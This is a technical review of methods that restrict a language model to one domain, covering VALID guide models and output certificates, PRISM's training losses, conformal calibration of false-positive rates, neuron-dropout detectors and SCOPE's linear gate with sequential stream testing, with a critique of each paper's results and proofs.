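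The guide model for Shakespeare's plays has only 33.7 million parameters, and about 32.8 million of them store the vocabulary (256,000 tokens with 128 parameters each). That leaves less than a million for everything else the model learns about the plays.

A guide model trained only on the target domain has never seen tax advice or computer code, so it should give them low probabilities. The operator doesn't need examples of unwanted replies. The guide can also be bad at the task itself. On a toy task with strings of characters, a small guide model produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model. Emde and colleagues conclude that a guide only has to distinguish text in the target domain from other text.

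Emde and colleagues also trained two smaller medical guides and tested all three on replies written by L. At an FPR of 10%, the median log₁₀ constriction ratio on OOD replies was 24 for the guide with 27 million parameters, 35 for the 60-million guide and 33 for the 184-million guide. The smallest guide was clearly worse, but tripling the size of the middle one brought no further gain on this measure. They suspect that the largest guide had begun to overfit its limited training data. It still reached a given domain certificate with the fewest false positives, so they cautiously favour larger guides.

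### Starting from a pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues argue that a guide trained from scratch on a narrow domain learns mostly surface features, such as style and terminology. An operator may also have far fewer than 200,000 examples. The researchers therefore start with Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, and adjust only about 5.6 million of them.

Pretraining alone doesn't produce a usable guide. Without fine-tuning, the Llama model had an AUROC of 0.286 on the paper's main test, worse than chance. Its training text was general, so it also gives fluent tax advice a high probability. The likelihood ratio then measures how much L gains from its larger size and from seeing the question, which may well be more for technical medical answers than for ordinary conversation.

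PRISM therefore trains the guide to give OOD replies low scores. The training set has 20,000 medical replies and about 20,000 others, drawn from SQuAD, ShareGPT and Magpie. Zhang and colleagues note that OOD replies are easy to collect, because an operator can take a general chat dataset and remove the medical conversations. They leave out nonsense text because they expect L's replies to be grammatical and coherent.

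The disadvantage is that the operator has to choose the examples. The training objective doesn't cover kinds of text missing from the 20,000 OOD replies, and the pretrained model may still give such text high probabilities.

### PRISM's four training losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. All four versions of PRISM use the same data but different losses. Two of them include the usual loss for language models, cross-entropy on the ID replies:

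L_CE = −average over ID replies of log G(y)

This loss falls as the guide gives medical replies higher probabilities. It can never fall below zero, because a probability can't exceed one.

**Gradient ascent (GA)** adds the opposite term for OOD replies:

L_GA = L_CE + average over OOD replies of log G(y)

The second term falls as the guide gives OOD replies lower probabilities. It has no lower limit because log G(y) goes to minus infinity as G(y) approaches zero. Making an OOD reply ten times less likely always lowers its term by 2.3, whether its probability was 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Training can make the guide worse on medical replies, as long as the OOD term falls by more than the cross-entropy rises.

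**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** limits this effect with a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning:

L_NPO = L_CE + (2/β) × average over OOD replies of log[1 + (G(y)/ref(y))^β]

As G(y) approaches zero, the fraction vanishes and the second term approaches log 1 = 0, so the loss can't fall forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed the method for unlearning, which means removing the influence of selected training data from a model. They show that its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

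W = 2G(y)^β / [G(y)^β + ref(y)^β]

At the start of training, G(y) equals ref(y), so W is 1. With PRISM's setting of β = 0.1, W falls to 0.18 once a reply has become 10¹⁰ times less likely, and to 0.002 at 10³⁰ times, where training has almost stopped lowering that reply's probability. A smaller β delays this slowdown, and as β approaches zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** compares replies in pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to train language models on human judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. PRISM has no human judgements, so it pairs a random medical reply, y⁺, with a random OOD reply, y⁻, and treats the medical one as preferred. The loss for a pair is

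L_DPO = −log σ(β × [log(G(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − log(G(y⁻)/ref(y⁻))])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The two logarithms measure how far training has moved each reply from its starting probability. Suppose the medical reply has become e¹⁰ times more likely and the OOD reply e²⁰ times less likely. The difference is 30, multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 3, and σ(3) = 0.95, so the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05 and little pressure remains. Only the difference matters, so both replies could also become less likely, provided the OOD reply falls further. PRISM adds no cross-entropy term here, and nothing else in the loss keeps the medical probabilities high.

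**Binary classification (BC)** stops treating the guide as a language model. Zhang and colleagues attach a new output layer that gives each reply a single score s(y), which can be any real number. With z = 1 for ID replies and z = 0 for OOD replies, the standard loss is

L_BC = −average of [z log σ(s(y)) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(s(y)))]

The PRISM paper omits the first logarithm from this equation, presumably by mistake. A score of 4 gives σ(4) = 0.98, so the loss is 0.02 if the reply is medical and 4.02 if it isn't. The classifier can use the whole reply at once and never has to predict the next token.

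### Results on familiar OOD sources

The table shows the PRISM paper's main test, with 1,000 medical and 1,000 OOD replies taken from the datasets. The general model has one attempt (T = 1). J is Youden's J, and the last column gives the median constriction ratio as a logarithm.

| Guide | FPR | TPR | J | Log of median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.031 | 0.196 | 0.165 | −365 |
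| VALID, 20,000 medical pairs | 0.041 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 183 |
| VALID, 200,000 medical pairs | 0.027 | 0.924 | 0.897 | 155 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.016 | 0.968 | 0.952 | 14,997 |
| PRISM, NPO | 0.012 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 94 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 48 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 3,217 |

Binary classification is the best detector here. The other PRISM versions improve on VALID less than the paper's emphasis on near-perfect detection suggests. With the same amount of medical data, VALID catches 964 of the OOD replies and gradient ascent catches 968. They differ more in false positives, with 41 for VALID and 16 for gradient ascent.

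The test also favours PRISM, because the OOD replies in the test set come from the same three sources as PRISM's OOD training data. VALID's guides were not trained on any of these sources. However, Zhang and colleagues used VALID's own guide to remove medical conversations from Magpie for both the training and test sets, which favours VALID. This would also have removed the non-medical conversations that VALID misclassifies as medical, and VALID would have failed to detect those as OOD in the test.

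### How gradient ascent inflates the constriction ratio

Gradient ascent has the lowest J of the four PRISM versions and by far the highest constriction ratio. NPO detects slightly better than gradient ascent, but the logarithm of its constriction ratio is about 160 times smaller, and is also smaller than VALID's.

The loss explains most of this. At a fixed threshold, lowering log G(y) for an OOD reply raises the logarithm of its constriction ratio by the same amount, and gradient ascent directly lowers the average of log G(y). A high ratio on similar replies shows that training lowered log G(y), but not that the guide separates OOD text from in-domain text any better.

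If more training lowered the probability that the guide assigns to each token of the OOD reply in the ten-token example from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰, the bound would fall from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁹⁴ and the constriction ratio would rise from 10⁴ to 10⁸⁴. VALID rejects the reply in both cases, and both bounds are too small to matter in practice.

A wide margin lets the operator raise the threshold k to accept more medical answers and still have a tight bound on the OOD replies in the dataset. But a high threshold weakens the certificate for every other reply. On the mathematics test, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 149.2 for gradient ascent and 4.3 for VALID. If a new OOD reply has ten tokens and each guide gives them an average probability of 0.01, VALID's bound is (2^4.3 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷. With the threshold of 149.2, the bound exceeds 1 unless the average token probability is below about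 10⁻⁴⁵. The certificate then covers only replies that training has made extremely improbable, and replies similar enough to have become so with them.

A lower threshold might have worked equally well. Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds by maximising J, which is constant across any gap between the ID and OOD scores. Maximising J therefore gives no reason to prefer the lower end of the gap, where the bounds are tightest.

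Gradient ascent is also hard to control. In the NPO paper's unlearning experiments, it soon led to "catastrophic collapse", in which the model loses its general abilities and writes gibberish. Adding a cross-entropy term on the data to be kept didn't reliably prevent this. For a simple logistic model, the NPO paper proves that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Gibberish doesn't matter for a guide, which never generates text, but a collapse in the probabilities of medical replies would cause false positives. PRISM trains with gradient ascent for one pass over the data and with NPO and DPO for five. The short run may have limited the damage, though according to the NPO paper the right stopping point varies unpredictably between tasks.

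### A classifier score inside the certificate

A guide trained by binary classification doesn't give a probability for each string. VALID's proof requires only a fixed number G(y) ≥ 0 that doesn't depend on the prompt, but a classifier's raw score can be negative. The score has to be converted first, and the PRISM paper doesn't explain how.

One option is G(y) = σ(s(y)), which lies between 0 and 1. But VALID divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens, so this score would hardly affect long replies. Even σ(s(y)) = 10⁻⁵ changes the average for a 100-token reply by only 0.17 bits per token. Another option is to treat the score as an average log-probability per token and set G(y) = 2^(s(y)N), where N is the number of tokens. The published ratios have logarithms in the thousands, which suggests something closer to this option. Both choices are non-negative, so VALID's bound on each string holds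 with either.

A blocklist satisfies the same theorem, and a strong classifier makes VALID behave much like a blocklist. This may be why PRISM's classifier kept the same PubMedQA score when the required certificate tightened from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. The classifier probably gives nearly all OOD replies extremely low scores and nearly all medical replies high ones.

A language model's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to at most one, unlike a classifier's scores. This limits how many strings can have a useless certificate, meaning a bound of 1 or more. If a string y of N tokens has such a bound, the guide's probability G(y) is at least 2^(−kN)/T, so there can be at most 2^(kN) × T such strings. With ten tokens, T = 1 and k = 4.8, VALID's threshold in the main test, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of that length, so nearly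 all of them have a bound below 1, whatever the guide has learned.

The limit is weaker than it looks, because most strings are gibberish that no attacker wants, and 3 × 10¹⁴ leaves room for many sensible sentences. But a classifier has no such limit, and could give a high score to every string outside its training data without violating the theorem. For a language model, the limit becomes useless once k exceeds about 16 bits per token, because 2^(kN) is then larger than the number of possible strings. Gradient ascent's threshold of 149.2 is far above that.

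A classifier doesn't define a probability distribution over replies and can't generate them, so the operator also can't estimate the total risk from samples. Its constriction ratio is also partly arbitrary. Suppose a classifier gives every medical reply a score of 5 and every OOD reply a score of −5. Multiplying all its scores by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but with G(y) = 2^(s(y)N) it widens the gap between the two groups from 10 to 100 bits per token. With a suitable threshold, this makes the bounds on OOD replies far tighter, even though the classifier is no better at distinguishing them from medical replies.

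### More medical data does not always help

Zhang and colleagues retrained VALID's guide on smaller samples of PubMedQA and compared the results with the released guide, which Emde and colleagues had trained on all 200,000 pairs.

| Medical pairs | Threshold k | FPR | TPR | Log of median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.4 | 0.024 | 0.958 | 162 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 0.028 | 0.968 | 196 |
| 15,000 | 7.3 | 0.024 | 0.966 | 177 |
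| 20,000 | 6.9 | 0.041 | 0.964 | 183 |
| 200,000 | 4.8 | 0.027 | 0.924 | 155 |

The threshold falls steadily, probably because a guide trained on more data gives medical replies higher probabilities, which lowers their likelihood ratios. Detection doesn't improve as the threshold falls. The differences in TPR between 5,000 and 20,000 pairs are small enough to be sampling error, but the drop at 200,000 is probably real.

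Zhang and colleagues suggest that training from scratch needs much more data before it improves consistently. That could explain a flat curve, but not why 5,000 pairs gave better results than 200,000. A guide also learns ordinary English from medical text, so training on more of it may raise the probabilities of OOD replies too, which would weaken the argument for an ignorant guide. Differences in how the released and retrained guides were trained could also be responsible. On replies written by L, however, the TPR rose from 0.882 with 5,000 pairs to 0.914 with 20,000, then slipped to 0.905 with 200,000.

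### Changing PRISM's settings

The constant β controls how strongly the reference model restrains training. Zhang and colleagues varied it for DPO on the medical test.

| β | FPR | TPR | Log of median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.992 | 892 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.996 | 806 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.785 | 9 |

The table gives only weak support for the paper's claim of a fundamental trade-off between detection and tight bounds. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by 19 but changes J only from 0.959 to 0.955. Per thousand replies of each kind, the guide rejects 21 more medical replies and catches 17 more OOD replies. At β = 0.5, both detection and the bounds are much worse. The paper also suggests that the reference model keeps NPO and DPO from learning a sharp boundary between ID and OOD replies. This may be true at high values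 of β such as 0.5, but at β = 0.1 both methods had a higher J than gradient ascent, which has no reference model.

Allowing more than one attempt per request affects PRISM's FPR and bounds much as it affects VALID's, and doesn't change the ranking of the methods. However, the number of attempts needed depends on the guide. If each reply to a prompt has a probability φ of rejection and at most T attempts are allowed, Emde and colleagues show that the expected number of attempts is (1 − φᵀ)/(1 − φ). With T = 5, a medical question whose replies are rejected 2.7% of the time needs 1.03 attempts on average. An OOD request whose replies are rejected 92.4% of the time needs 4.3, and with a perfect guide it always needs five. A better guide therefore increases the computation needed to refuse OOD requests, which matters to an operator who restricts the domain partly to save computing costs.

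Zhang and colleagues also replaced the Llama guide with Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from another family, and concluded that PRISM is robust to the choice of guide. The results support this for binary classification, which again had an FPR of 0.001 and a TPR of 1.000. (The text gives the FPR as 1.10 × 10⁻⁵, but a single mistake in 1,000 medical replies makes it 0.001.) With gradient ascent, however, the FPR rose from 0.016 to 0.104, so the guide rejected about one medical answer in ten, while the TPR rose only from 0.968 to 0.984. The logarithm of the median constriction ratio also rose, from 14,997 to 25,831, so choosing the guide with the higher ratio would have meant choosing the one with more than six times as many false positives.

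### Pretraining or OOD examples

Unlike VALID's guide, PRISM's is pretrained and also learns from OOD replies. The experiments don't include a pretrained guide fine-tuned only on medical replies, or a guide trained from scratch with the OOD replies added, so they can't show which change produced the improvement.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining could be enough. The likelihood ratio in the 2024 paper on fine-tuned models as detectors separated newsgroup posts from film-review sentences perfectly without any OOD examples. That ratio compared a 7-billion-parameter model with its own fine-tuned version, so the result may not carry over to a 1-billion-parameter guide for Llama 3. If it does, an operator could have a guide that models language as well as PRISM's and, like VALID's, needs no examples of unwanted text.

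## Limiting false positives with calibration data

The operator chooses a limit ε on the false positive rate (FPR), and conformal calibration sets a threshold that keeps the FPR within that limit on average. The method works with any score and needs no out-of-distribution (OOD) text, only in-distribution (ID) texts that were not used to build the detector. In this section, ε always means this limit, not a bound on the probability of a reply.

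### Ranking a new text among old ones

In split conformal calibration, the operator scores M held-out ID texts, with higher scores for texts that look more foreign, and sorts the scores. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector rejects a text if its score is above τ.

With M = 99 and ε = 0.05, k is 95. The 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores is the fifth highest, so the detector rejects a new text only if at most four calibration texts score as high or higher, which places the new text among the top five of all 100. If the new text is ID and exchangeable with the calibration texts, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of rejection is 5/100.

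For other values of M and ε, the false-positive probability is (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1) by the same argument, which is never above ε. Ties can only lower this probability, because a score equal to τ passes. The proof doesn't depend on how good the score is, so a detector that assigned random scores would also reject 5% of ID texts, but it would reject only 5% of OOD texts too.

With ε = 0.05 and fewer than 19 calibration texts, k is larger than M, so the detector has to accept every text. Limiting the false positive rate to 1% requires at least 99 calibration texts.

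Many papers describe the same rule with a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as x's) / (M + 1)

Rejecting x when p(x) ≤ ε gives the same decisions. In the example, a text has a p-value of 0.05 if four calibration scores are higher than its own.

### One detector can exceed the limit

The 5% is an average over random calibration sets as well as random new texts. An operator draws one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold for every request, so they care about the true FPR of that one detector. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this FPR exactly follows a Beta distribution when no scores are tied. In the example, the distribution is Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets produce a detector with a true FPR above 5%, 28% produce one above 6%, and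 2.5% produce one above 10%.

With larger calibration sets, the false positive rate varies less from one set to another. With 9,999 texts, its standard deviation is only 0.2 percentage points, but nearly half of all calibration sets still produce a detector whose rate is slightly above the limit. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that conclusions from ordinary conformal p-values may be systematically invalid for many users with "unlucky" calibration data.

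An operator who wants to limit the FPR of their own detector can set a stricter threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) uses the binomial distribution to derive the condition this threshold must meet. With 99 calibration texts, setting τ to the second highest score instead of the fifth highest keeps the true FPR at or below 5% for 96% of calibration sets. The average FPR falls to 2%, but the detector will usually catch fewer OOD texts.

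### The price in true positives

Calibration limits only false positives. Without information about the OOD source, no method can guarantee a true positive rate (TPR), so researchers measure it after setting the threshold.

The loss can be large, as Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, found with classifiers that screen email. Legitimate email takes the place of ID text, and phishing and spam are the positives. This is not an OOD test, because the unwanted class is known in advance, but the calibration is the same. Bista and colleagues calibrate on 2,000 legitimate emails and let the p-value decide what happens to a new one:

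- Above 0.10, the system clears the email without review.
- From 0.10 down to 0.01, an analyst reviews it.
- From 0.01 down to 0.005, a specialist does.
- At 0.005 or below, the system blocks it automatically.

Each cut-off limits the share of legitimate email that receives its action or a stricter one. On average, at most 1% of legitimate email is sent to a specialist or blocked automatically. The table compares the cut-off for this 1% limit with a threshold tuned on validation data for the same limit.

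| Classifier | FPR, tuned | FPR, calibrated | TPR, tuned | TPR, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o returned only ten different scores, so no threshold gave an FPR between 0.1% and 1.5%. Averaging three randomized runs produced 105 different scores and raised the calibrated TPR to 73.2%, with an FPR of 0.5%. Bista and colleagues would not deploy the single-run GPT-4o detector at this limit. They also repeated the BERT calibration with random subsets of the legitimate emails. With 100 emails, the FPR averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some of those detectors had an FPR above 1%.

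Differences in text length can also reduce true positives. In *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) calibrate detectors of machine-written text on human-written text. In their data, longer texts had higher scores, so a single threshold τ missed many short machine-written texts. They group the calibration texts into length ranges and compute a separate τ for each. This limits the FPR within every range, and the same step could help OOD detectors whose scores depend on length. But each range needs enough calibration texts.

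### Removing neurons until the answer changes

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal calibration to language models that specialize in one branch of medicine. To judge a user's request, the detector has to generate replies to it. The method relies on the idea that a specialized model stores knowledge of its field redundantly, across many neurons that each take part in several concepts. An answer within that field should therefore survive more damage to the network than an answer on another subject.

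For each request, the detector follows these steps at one layer of the model:

1. Generate the normal reply and list the 30 neurons that are most active on its last token.
2. Switch off five of them and generate the reply again.
3. Ask GPT-4o-mini whether the new reply means the same as the original.
4. If it does, switch off five more and repeat, up to 30 neurons.

The "dropout tolerance" is the share of the layer's neurons that the detector had to switch off to change the answer. The score is one minus this share, so an answer that is easy to change gets a high score. The detector compares this score with the scores of calibration requests to get a p-value for the layer.

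Gupta and colleagues repeat this at layers 7, 15 and 22 and combine the three p-values. Because the layers belong to the same model, their results may be correlated in any way. Twice the average is a valid p-value under any such correlation, but the average alone is not. With p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07, the average is 0.04 and the combined value is 0.08, so a detector with ε = 0.05 accepts the request. The published algorithm omits the doubling, although the accompanying text requires it. Without the doubling, the proof limits the FPR only to 2ε.

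The researchers tested EYE-LLaMA, which answers questions about ophthalmology, and MentaLLaMA, which analyses social media posts for signs of mental illness. Both are based on Llama 2. The OOD requests came from COVID-QA (2,019 question-answer pairs based on scientific articles) and MedMCQA (a large set of multiple-choice medical exam questions). The researchers removed MedMCQA's ophthalmology questions when testing EYE-LLaMA. The table shows the AUROC.

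| Detector | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Three layers combined | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Each model's ID data also served as OOD text for the other. The combined detector scored 0.93 for MentaLLaMA on eye questions and 0.82 for EYE-LLaMA on mental health posts.

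In the first two rows of the table, the AUROC rises from 0.53 with scores to 0.77 with p-values. This is surprising, because a higher score never gives a higher p-value, so the conversion should leave the ranking almost unchanged. Something else must differ between the rows, perhaps the treatment of requests whose answers never changed. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which also makes the high combined figures less convincing.

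The detector may also be responding partly to question format instead of subject, since MedMCQA consists entirely of multiple-choice questions. Among the eye questions whose answers changed most easily, 41% asked the model to choose between options, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only after more than 30 neurons were removed.

With EYE-LLaMA, the measured false positive rate (FPR) stayed below the limit ε at every setting from 0 to 0.5, but with MentaLLaMA it exceeded ε at some of the higher settings. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough, but the missing factor of two could also be responsible.

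Some answers also stay the same when all 30 neurons are removed, which leaves the score undefined. This happened for 9% of eye questions at layer 7 and 44% at layer 22. The detector then averages only the layers with a defined score, or accepts the request if there are none. The proof doesn't cover these cases because it assumes a valid p-value from every layer. Assigning the lowest possible score wherever the score is undefined, both in calibration and in use, would fix the problem.

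Coarse scores may prevent the detector from working at a low ε, as they did for GPT-4o on email. Removing five neurons at a time, up to 30, allows at most six different scores per layer. For example, if 30% of ID requests changed at the first step, no request could have a p-value below 0.30 at that layer.

### A linear gate on one hidden layer

The dropout method can require 18 extra replies for a single request. SCOPE, Li and colleagues' method, decides before the model generates any text, and in their test it increased the time for a forward pass from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

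SCOPE reads the hidden vector z of the request's last token. For every layer of the frozen language model, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on ID requests and a sample of OOD requests, the development set. Its score is

S(x) = σ(w · z(x) + b)

where w and b are the trained weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They keep the layer with the highest AUROC on OOD requests that they held back from training, then set τ by conformal calibration on separate ID requests. They call the result the Conformal Linear Gate.

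The search covers all layers because the boundary may be clearer in the middle of the network than at the end. A simpler gate, which uses only the direction from the average ID vector to the average OOD vector, worked nearly as well as the linear gate on film reviews. On banking requests, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.96 for the linear gate.

At ε = 0.05, the linear gate's measured FPR was between 1.1% and 4.5% on four of the five ID sets and 8.6% on the fifth, banking requests from CLINC150. The 8.6% is consistent with the theorem, which limits the average FPR over calibration sets.

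### Adding up evidence over a stream

A single rejection is weak evidence, since the gate also rejects some ID requests. SCOPE therefore runs a second test on the stream of decisions, to determine whether the gate rejects more often than it would on ID traffic. The baseline is

b = ε + 1/(M + 1)

The rank argument already limits the average FPR to ε, so the extra term adds a small margin. With M = 99 and ε = 0.05, b is 0.06.

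The test uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. Before the stream begins, the operator chooses an alternative rejection rate p₁ above b. After each request, SCOPE multiplies the evidence by

- p₁/b if the gate rejected the request, or
- (1 − p₁)/(1 − b) if the gate accepted it.

SCOPE declares a shift once the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false declaration.

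With b = 0.06, p₁ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, SCOPE declares a shift when the evidence reaches 20. The evidence starts at 1, and each rejection multiplies it by 8.33 and each acceptance by 0.53. Two rejections in a row raise it to 69. With one acceptance between them, it still reaches 37, but with two it reaches only 19.6 and the test continues.

The multiplication works like a series of bets in which a gambler stakes everything on each request. If the true rejection rate is exactly 6%, the expected multiplier is 0.06 × 8.33 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower rejection rate, they lose on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises in expectation has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The operator can therefore check the evidence after every request and stop at any time.

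The certificate applies to a stream of requests and doesn't identify any individual request as OOD. It can also miss occasional OOD requests. If 1% of traffic is OOD and the gate rejects all of it along with 5% of ID requests, the overall rejection rate is 5.95%, still below the 6% baseline. SCOPE then has no grounds to issue a certificate, however long the stream continues.

### Results on six kinds of traffic

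Li and colleagues report two numbers for the stream test. The certificate rate is the share of test streams in which the evidence reaches 1/α, and the stopping time is the number of requests needed to reach it. They put each set of test requests into 20 random orders and repeat the experiment with five random seeds. Reordering doesn't change the final product, since every request contributes the same factor in any position. A certificate rate between 0 and 1 therefore means that some orders reached the threshold along the way and others did not, or that the seeds gave different results.

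There are six test conditions:

- **Distant corpus:** film-review sentences as ID text, German–English translation data as the stream.
- **Different task:** newsgroup posts as ID text, pairs of sentences from the MNLI inference dataset as the stream.
- **Related domain:** travel requests as ID text, banking requests as the stream, both from CLINC150.
- **Same bank:** 38 types of request from Banking77 as ID text, the other 39 types as the stream.
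- **Paraphrases:** the same banking ID text, with 500 rewritten requests that keep their original meaning as the stream.
- **Control:** film-review sentences as ID text, more sentences from the same dataset as the stream.

The table compares the linear score with the Mahalanobis distance at the same layer, with ε = 0.05, p₁ = 0.30 and α = 0.01. The rejection rate is the TPR in the first four conditions and the FPR in the control.

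| Condition | Linear: AUROC | Linear: rejected | Linear: certificate rate | Distance: AUROC | Distance: rejected | Distance: certificate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant corpus | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Different task | 0.75 | 40% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Related domain | 0.98 | 94% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 92% | 1.00 |
| Same bank | 0.45 | 4% | 0.01 | 0.70 | 18% | 0.76 |
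| Paraphrases | 0.60 | 13% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.50 | 6% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues tested seven language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the distant corpus was easy for all of them. Larger models in the Qwen family generally reached certificates sooner, although this comparison used slightly different pairs of datasets.

On the different task, the distance score had the better AUROC but rejected none of the MNLI texts. Some newsgroup posts must be so far from the ID average that they push the threshold beyond nearly all of the MNLI texts. The linear gate rejected only 40% of the MNLI texts, yet 85% of the streams reached a certificate, because the test requires only a rejection rate well above the baseline. At these settings and b = 0.06, the evidence tends to grow once the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests.

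The paraphrases show that a high-confidence certificate can be unhelpful. A bank would want to answer a reworded question, but the distance score detected the change of wording and rejected all the paraphrases, while the linear gate rejected 13%. Whether those rejections count as true or false positives depends on how the operator defines the service.

The linear gate's failure on requests to the same bank conflicts with another result in the paper. In a separate test of the calibrated threshold, the gate caught 94.5% of unsupported Banking77 requests with an FPR of 1.4%. In the stream test, it caught 4%, and its AUROC of 0.45 was worse than chance. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The threshold test may have used the same types of unsupported request that the gate had trained on, while the stream contained new ones. If so, the 4% figure is the better guide to how the gate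 would handle requests that an operator did not anticipate.

### Does the average limit justify the stream test?

SCOPE's null hypothesis is that, on ID traffic, the gate's probability of rejecting the next request is at most b, whatever happened before. Ville's inequality requires this condition, and the stream test is valid whenever it holds. Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee the condition for a fixed gate, because it limits only the average FPR over calibration sets, and SCOPE uses one gate for the whole stream.

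With 99 calibration texts, 28% of gates have a true FPR above the baseline of 0.06. Adding texts doesn't fix this, because the margin of 1/(M + 1) shrinks faster than the spread between gates. With 999 texts, more than 40% of gates exceed their baseline, though by smaller amounts. The linear gate in the control condition may also have exceeded its baseline. It rejected about 6% of new sentences from the same dataset, and the baseline was about 0.052 if Li and colleagues calibrated on 10% of the condition's 5,000 ID sentences.

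A true FPR slightly above b does little harm, but a larger excess can matter. At SCOPE's default settings and b = 0.06, the probability of a false certificate should be at most 1%. If the gate's true FPR is 8%, the tightest bound on that probability from the same kind of argument is about 3.5%, and if the FPR is 10%, the bound is about 10%. If the FPR is above roughly 15%, a long enough stream of ordinary ID requests will almost certainly produce a certificate.

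Averaging over calibration sets doesn't rescue the hypothesis either. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact probability of each rank for the next ID text, given the ranks of the texts before it. For M = 99 and ε = 0.05, their formula gives a rejection probability of

(5 + number of earlier rejections) / (100 + number of earlier requests)

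When every request is in-distribution, the probability of a false rejection is 5/100 for the first request, 6/101 after one rejection, and 7/102, or 6.9%, after two in a row. The probability rises because each rejection makes it more likely that the operator drew an unlucky calibration set and the threshold is too low.

One fix is to replace b with an upper confidence limit for the gate's own FPR. With 99 calibration texts and τ at the fifth highest score, that limit is about 9% at 95% confidence. In the worked example, a rejection would then multiply the evidence by 5.6, and two in a row would still reach 20. The total risk of a false certificate is at most 10%, with 5% from the chance that the calibration set puts the limit below the gate's true FPR and 5% from the stream test.

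Kuang and Xia instead divide by the exact probability at each step, which limits the probability of a false alarm to α, averaged over calibration sets. In the worked example, the two rejections would multiply the evidence by 0.5/0.050 and then by 0.5/0.059, which gives 84. They also prove that a small calibration set limits how reliably any test without assumptions about the distribution can detect a shift, because even an endless stream of new traffic adds no information about the old traffic.

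SCOPE also detects a shift more slowly if ID traffic comes first. After 1,000 ID requests with 50 rejections, the evidence at the default settings and b = 0.06 is about 10⁻⁸⁷. If the traffic then changed completely, the gate would have to reject 127 requests in a row before SCOPE declared a shift. Restarting the evidence from 1 at regular intervals would shorten the delay, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds restarts into a related test by dividing the initial stake among possible starting times. That test keeps its limit on false alarms over the whole stream and provably adapts quickly when a shift follows a long stable period.

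## Moving a detector to a distant corpus

Conformal calibration limits false positives only while new ID texts are exchangeable with the calibration texts, so a change of corpus can break the limit. Whether it does depends on which text changes. Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different situations:

- New OOD text: users of a medical chatbot start asking for passages from *King Lear*, and the operator leaves the detector as it is.
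- Changed ID text: the operator wants the existing detector to accept another kind of text, such as answers about children's health or replies from a newer language model.
- A rebuilt system: a theatre uses the same method for a chatbot about Shakespeare's plays, with a new guide model and a new threshold.

Success in one of these situations is weak evidence about the other two.

### Which guarantees survive

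| Guarantee | New OOD text | Changed ID text | Rebuilt system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound on one reply | holds | holds, but may block good answers | holds with the new guide |
| Domain certificate | covers only the old OOD dataset | holds for the old OOD dataset | needs a new calculation |
| Local bound around one text | needs a calculation for each new text | needs a calculation for each new text | needs a new calculation |
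| Limit on false positives | holds | can fail | holds after new calibration |

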